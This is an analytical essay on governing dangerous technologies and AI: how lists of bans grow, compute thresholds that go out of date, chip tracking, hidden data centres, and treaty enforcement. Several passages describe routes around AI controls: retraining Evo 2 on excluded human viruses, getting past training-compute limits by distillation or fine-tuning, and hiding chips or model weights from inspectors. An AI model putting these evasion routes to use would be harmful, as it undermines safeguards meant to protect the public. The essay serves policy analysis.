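Dividing the Sun's light into agreed shares would add one more entry to a list that already covers engineered pathogens, first-strike weapons, seizures of power and sabotage of inspections. New inventions could keep adding entries until these proposals forbade nearly as much as the broad bans they were meant to avoid. Governments could also ignore the prohibitions, which would keep the list short in practice.

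### How fast new entries would arrive

Suppose that technologies that favor attack appear at a steady rate, and that each one needs a ban until defenses neutralize it. The number of bans in force then settles at

*N* = *r* × *T*,

where *r* is the number of such technologies that appear each year and *T* is the number of years it takes to neutralize each one. The same formula works for a shop. If 20 customers an hour come in and each stays half an hour, there are usually 10 in the shop. Nobody has measured *r* or *T* for dangerous technologies, so the figures in the table are only illustrations.

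| Case | New technologies per year | Years to neutralize each | Bans in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| AI speeds up discovery and defense tenfold | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| AI speeds up discovery tenfold and defense fivefold | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| AI speeds up discovery and the design of defenses tenfold, but their installation only twofold | 20 | 2.1 | 42 |
| Starting pace, but defenses never neutralize a tenth of the technologies | 2 | 5 for the rest | 19 after fifty years, and still rising |

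If AI makes both discovery and defense ten times faster, the list stays the same length but changes ten times as fast. Governments would need a new ban every two and a half weeks, and defenses would make each one obsolete after six months. A treaty that took two years to negotiate would arrive a year and a half after the defenses did. Governments could keep up only with standing rules that cover whole classes of technology in advance.

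Equal speed is probably too hopeful. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that defending against a new threat often depends on a response from the whole of society, which can happen only as fast as institutions act. The fourth case in the table allows for this by assuming that one of the five years goes into designing a defense and four into installing it. AI cuts the design to about five weeks, but installation still takes two years, so the list of bans grows.

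Discoveries can also surprise the people who make them. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they thought would stay inert added to the explosion. Defenders can't start work on a danger that nobody has noticed. Nielsen's main fear about superintelligence is that it would find such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people do.

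The last case is the worst because faster defense doesn't fix it. At the starting pace, the list gains one permanent ban every five years. If AI then sped up both discovery and defense tenfold, the list would gain two permanent bans every year, and after fifty years 109 bans would be in force.

A technology can leave the list without becoming harmless. Matches are legal, but as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year, about 1.7 percent of its output, on fire safety measures such as safer materials, alarms and building codes. Each ban that a society lifts may add a permanent expense like this, and ten as large would take 17 percent of output. Abundance helps most here, since a far richer society could afford many such expenses.

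The length of the list also depends on how broadly lawmakers write each ban. A rule against unscreened gene synthesis covers germs that nobody has designed yet, so new germs need not add entries. But broad rules forbid more harmless activity, so a short list can still restrict a great deal.

### How one ban turns into many

Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of nature has both good and bad uses, because people who learn to make a virus less harmful usually also learn to make it more harmful. One of his examples is Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA from about 128,000 organisms and viruses. The institute left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, and the model was very bad at producing human viruses. Anyone could almost certainly undo this by training the published model further on the missing viruses. Gene therapists have a good reason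 to do so, since they use altered human viruses to carry genes into cells. A ban on this training would block useful medicine, and people could exploit a medical exemption by pretending to be gene therapists.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that a ban on dangerous AI would have to reach even further. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. To stop people from training such models, governments would limit the computing power used for training, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track every new chip, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. To enforce the limits on research,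 they might regularly interview scientists about their work.

Barnett's plan leaves people free to run today's models. If someone trained a dangerous model anyway, inspectors would also have to watch small groups of chips, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett argues that an early ban on training is less intrusive, since it could spare governments a much broader ban later. This is a serious challenge to Buterin and others who would rather wait and build defenses, because waiting could make the eventual list longer.

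Limits on research would be hard to leave off the list. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past improvements in AI methods researchers could still have found under a limit on computing power. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress much. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models out of reach for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as computing power.

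Supporting rules multiply in other ways too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Together they contain 34 kinds of measure, from tamper-proof cameras to monitoring where researchers work, all supporting what is basically one ban.

Governments also tend to keep rules after the reasons for them are gone, so in practice *T* is the time until a ban is repealed, which may be much longer than defenders need to make it unnecessary. If defenders need five years and repeal takes another fifteen, banning two new technologies a year leads to 40 bans in force at once instead of 10.

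### Controls that expire

Many of these rules rely on chokepoints, such as the few factories that make advanced chips. A chokepoint works only while the dangerous activity needs what passes through it. Buterin calls his soft pause a stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

His estimate looks about right for training AI models and too slow for using them. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 13 in five years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. According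 to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the performance of the best AI models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Test scores may overstate the abilities of small models, but even a two-year lag would be much shorter than five.

Training is harder for inspectors to detect when it takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think satellites can usually find an undisguised facility with 10,000 of these, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

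The table shows how long it would take for a model that needs 100,000 H100s today to need only the number in each row, if chips didn't improve. The columns use the range of estimates Barnett cites, 3 to 60, and Epoch's figure of 6.

| H100s needed | Need falls 3 times a year | Need falls 6 times a year | Need falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
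| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 2.8 years |

Legal limits on training go out of date just as quickly. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year and governments revise the limit every three years, the limit will be 216 times too high by the time they change it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends letting regulators revise limits quickly and set them using tests of what models can do. Developers can also get around a training limit, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, by giving a model more computing power while it answers, training a small model to copy a large one, or adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation.

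Some abilities may stay scarce anyway. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask when a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance when its training uses *C* units of effective computing power. Better chips and methods multiply the small developer's *C* by *a* every year, while the big spender's grows by a larger factor, *b*. If both start at *C*₀, the gap after *t* years is

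*P*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*₀) − *P*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*₀).

This gap always shrinks to zero if performance has a ceiling. If performance has no ceiling and grows smoothly, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of *C*, which rises by only about 0.7 when *C* is squared.

Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, one developer's lead over another can grow and then shrink. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's success rate at some task is *C*/(*C* + 100), both developers start with *C* = 1, and *C* grows sixfold a year for the small developer and eighteenfold for the large one. The large developer leads by 10 percentage points after one year, 50 after two, 30 after three and 1 after five. A control that keeps its model out of other hands would be valuable in the second year and nearly useless by the fifth.

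This difference probably divides the short list. Designing a germ that can start a pandemic seems to have a ceiling, because a better model adds little once a design works. The number of people who could break a ban on pathogens would therefore grow every year. Seizing power depends on being stronger than everyone else, so a developer who stays ahead keeps the advantage. Enforcers of a ban on seizing power would need to watch only a few companies and states, and the ban could stay enforceable for much longer.

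### How governments could hollow out the list

A week of talks in Geneva in November 2026 provides the best recent evidence of how willing states are to bind themselves. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On November 21, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They left open whether it would be binding.

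The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a deal. If each had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 percent. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside this framework. Campaigners against landmines went outside the convention in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia announced they would leave it.

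Autonomous weapons are hard to ban because they are useful in battle and the states that make them have a veto. Governments have more easily accepted bans on weapons they expected little from, such as germ weapons in the 1970s. Pandemic germs would endanger their own makers, so a ban on them should be easier to agree on than one on autonomous weapons. A ban on first-strike weapons would be about as hard as one on autonomous weapons, since the states that would have to give them up gain the most from having them.

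Exempting armed forces could make a ban ineffective even if everyone signed it, and Buterin designed his soft pause to prevent such exemptions. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone count the chips at secret military sites, and that they may stockpile chips before a ban begins. A closed site weakens the agreement even if it holds nothing forbidden, because rivals who can't see inside have to plan for the possibility that it does.

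States could also cheat in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and they think around a million may be impossible to account for. A million chips would be enough for ten hidden facilities of 100,000 each, though even one facility of that size would be difficult to conceal. A finished model is much easier to hide, because even the largest published models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors therefore could not confirm that a state had deleted every copy.

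Over a long enough period, somebody will probably cheat. If ten capable states each had a 1 percent chance per year of starting a secret program, the chance of at least one program within twenty years would be about 87 percent. An agreement that fails after a single violation would be unlikely to last.

### The rule that nobody can leave

Most treaties let their members withdraw, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. For the worst dangers, one departure could put everyone at risk. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement's controls must cover anyone with enough capacity to break it, so a state would not be exempt if it refused to sign.

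In Nozick's framework too, no community may opt out of the rule against conquering the others. Each of these proposals, however decentralized, needs a small part that works like a government.

For AI hardware, control of supply could provide most of the enforcement, since advanced chips depend on TSMC, on the one company that makes its printing machines and on three makers of fast memory. A state that left the agreement would be legally free of its limits but would get no new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this supply chain to stay concentrated for years. Gene synthesis has no comparable chokepoint, so a state that refused to screen orders would lose little. Other countries could stop selling it equipment and vaccines, but if that failed, they would have to accept the risk or threaten harsher measures.

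A body strong enough to stop anyone from leaving could itself become the danger. Assadi suggests that AI systems could enforce rules indefinitely, since they need not age or die and their operators could reset them if their goals drifted. This would keep the rules from weakening, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. For example, a ban on a germ would stay in force as long as the machines kept running, even if the germ no longer threatened anyone.

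### The ratchet toward lockdown

Some critics expect governments to build such a body gradually, whether or not anybody plans one. In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht argues that modern states have always taken control of technology that threatened their monopoly on force, and will do the same with AI. In his account, officials respond to each scare with sweeping restrictions, critics force a partial retreat, and the rest stay in place. If each scare added three restrictions and critics got two removed, ten scares would leave ten restrictions.

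Leicht thinks this has already begun. The US administration stopped Anthropic from giving more people access through Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back a series of models, although no law authorized it to do so. Secrecy makes such controls harder to reverse, because once officials classify information about a model's dangers, intelligence agencies can claim that only they can judge it.

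Leicht also disagrees with Buterin about how long control can last. Governments failed to hold back the printing press and, in the 1990s, encryption software, but Leicht argues that AI is different because a government that controls the best systems and the chips can use them to detect imitators and stay ahead of everyone else. This seems plausible within one country but less so worldwide, because Chinese companies publish strong models that no American agency can recall. The likeliest result may be tight control over law-abiding Americans and little over anyone else.

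Leicht takes the security risks seriously and doubts that outright opposition to government control would work. He would instead spread authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside organizations that test AI systems. If the outside organizations became better at testing than the National Security Agency, the government would find it harder to justify moving the work into secret. He also wants Congress to legislate soon, because laws passed during a crisis tend to give the executive more power.

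### One enforcer or many

Enforcement can fail because somebody captures the enforcer, because the enforcer acts too slowly, or because everyone leaves the work to others. The table compares a single enforcer with three ways of sharing the job.

| Arrangement | Capture | Slowness | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single enforcer | One coup or corrupt leader is enough | Can act within hours | Low, because it can make everyone pay |
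| Rivals inspect each other | Difficult, because each side relies on its own inspectors | Slow if they must agree on what to do about a violation | High, because each hopes that another will complain |
| Several key-holders | Difficult if they are truly independent | Depends on how many must act | Low, because each has a definite job |
| Defenses that many people own | No center to capture, but a shared supplier could fail everyone | Slow to install, immediate in use | High, because people also gain from their neighbors' defenses |

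Sharing authority among several institutions makes capture much less likely. Suppose a single enforcer has a 10 percent chance of being captured. If five such institutions hold keys, any three can act together, and each is captured independently, the chance that three or more are captured is about 0.9 percent. The advantage mostly disappears if all five are in the same country or run the same vulnerable software, because whoever captures one can probably capture the rest.

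Mutual inspection is weaker than it looks. Suppose a violation will cost each inspecting state *b* if nobody reports it, while reporting costs *c*, because the violator will retaliate. Each state would prefer that another one spoke up. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If *n* states decide independently and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody reports is

(*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

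Adding inspecting states raises the chance that none of them reports a violation. If reporting harms a state a tenth as much as the violation does, that chance is 1 percent with two inspecting states and almost 8 percent with ten. Software that sent the same alert to every member at once would remove the temptation to leave reporting to others, and structured transparency could limit the alert to the violation itself.

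Someone still has to respond to the alert, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. A group can avoid some of the delay in responding by agreeing on the penalty in advance, or by choosing a design in which doing nothing is safe, as in Buterin's soft pause.

Nielsen worries about the people who run surveillance, and he doesn't want safety to depend on authorities that everyone has to trust. He prefers systems designed to protect the people being watched. For example, homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, would let software check a customer's gene synthesis order while keeping it secret. He admits that nobody yet knows how to make surveillance in general both effective and safe from abuse.

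The best arrangement depends on the ban. A slow response is the worst failure against a pathogen, so automatic screening and defenses already in place are more useful than a committee. With a ban on seizing power, the worst failure is capture of the enforcer, because the enforcer would be one of the most likely to break the ban. Several independent bodies that can refuse chips or signatures but command no troops are better for that ban than a single strong one.

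### What would keep the list stable

For the list to stay short, defense has to speed up about as much as discovery, including the slow work of installing it. Governments can help by starting early. Nielsen passes on an observation that laboratories built to contain dangerous germs cost only a small multiple of ordinary San Francisco property per square foot, so a rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer if it had to. Nearly every new danger also has to be one that defenses can eventually handle. Nobody knows whether this is true, and governments can't make it true.

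Every ban needs a way to end. An independent panel could check each year whether defenses would hold without the ban, and the ban could lapse unless the panel renewed it. Limits on computing power need more frequent changes to tighten them, because a fixed limit soon permits what it was supposed to stop. Letting regulators tighten a limit quickly is risky, so a legislature should be able to overrule them.

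Agreements also have to survive some cheating. If armies refuse inspection, an agreement is safe only when its members could withstand the largest army outside it. A weapons agreement needs defenses good enough that a modest hidden force gains little. An AI agreement could survive a hidden data center only if the cheater would still be far from a decisive strategic advantage when the others found out.

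Timing matters because some mistakes are much harder to reverse than others. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo progress in training methods or recall a dangerous model after its release, but he thinks governments could still reverse a refusal to accept inspections or a failure to punish violations. Governments can therefore repair a weak treaty later, but they can't take back a published method for making a weapon.

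The ban on seizing power could meet most of these conditions for some time, because only a few companies and states could break it and the others have strong reasons to watch them. The ban on pathogens is the least stable, since AI will probably let more people break it each year. It can hold only if clean air, early detection and fast vaccines are widespread before screening stops working.
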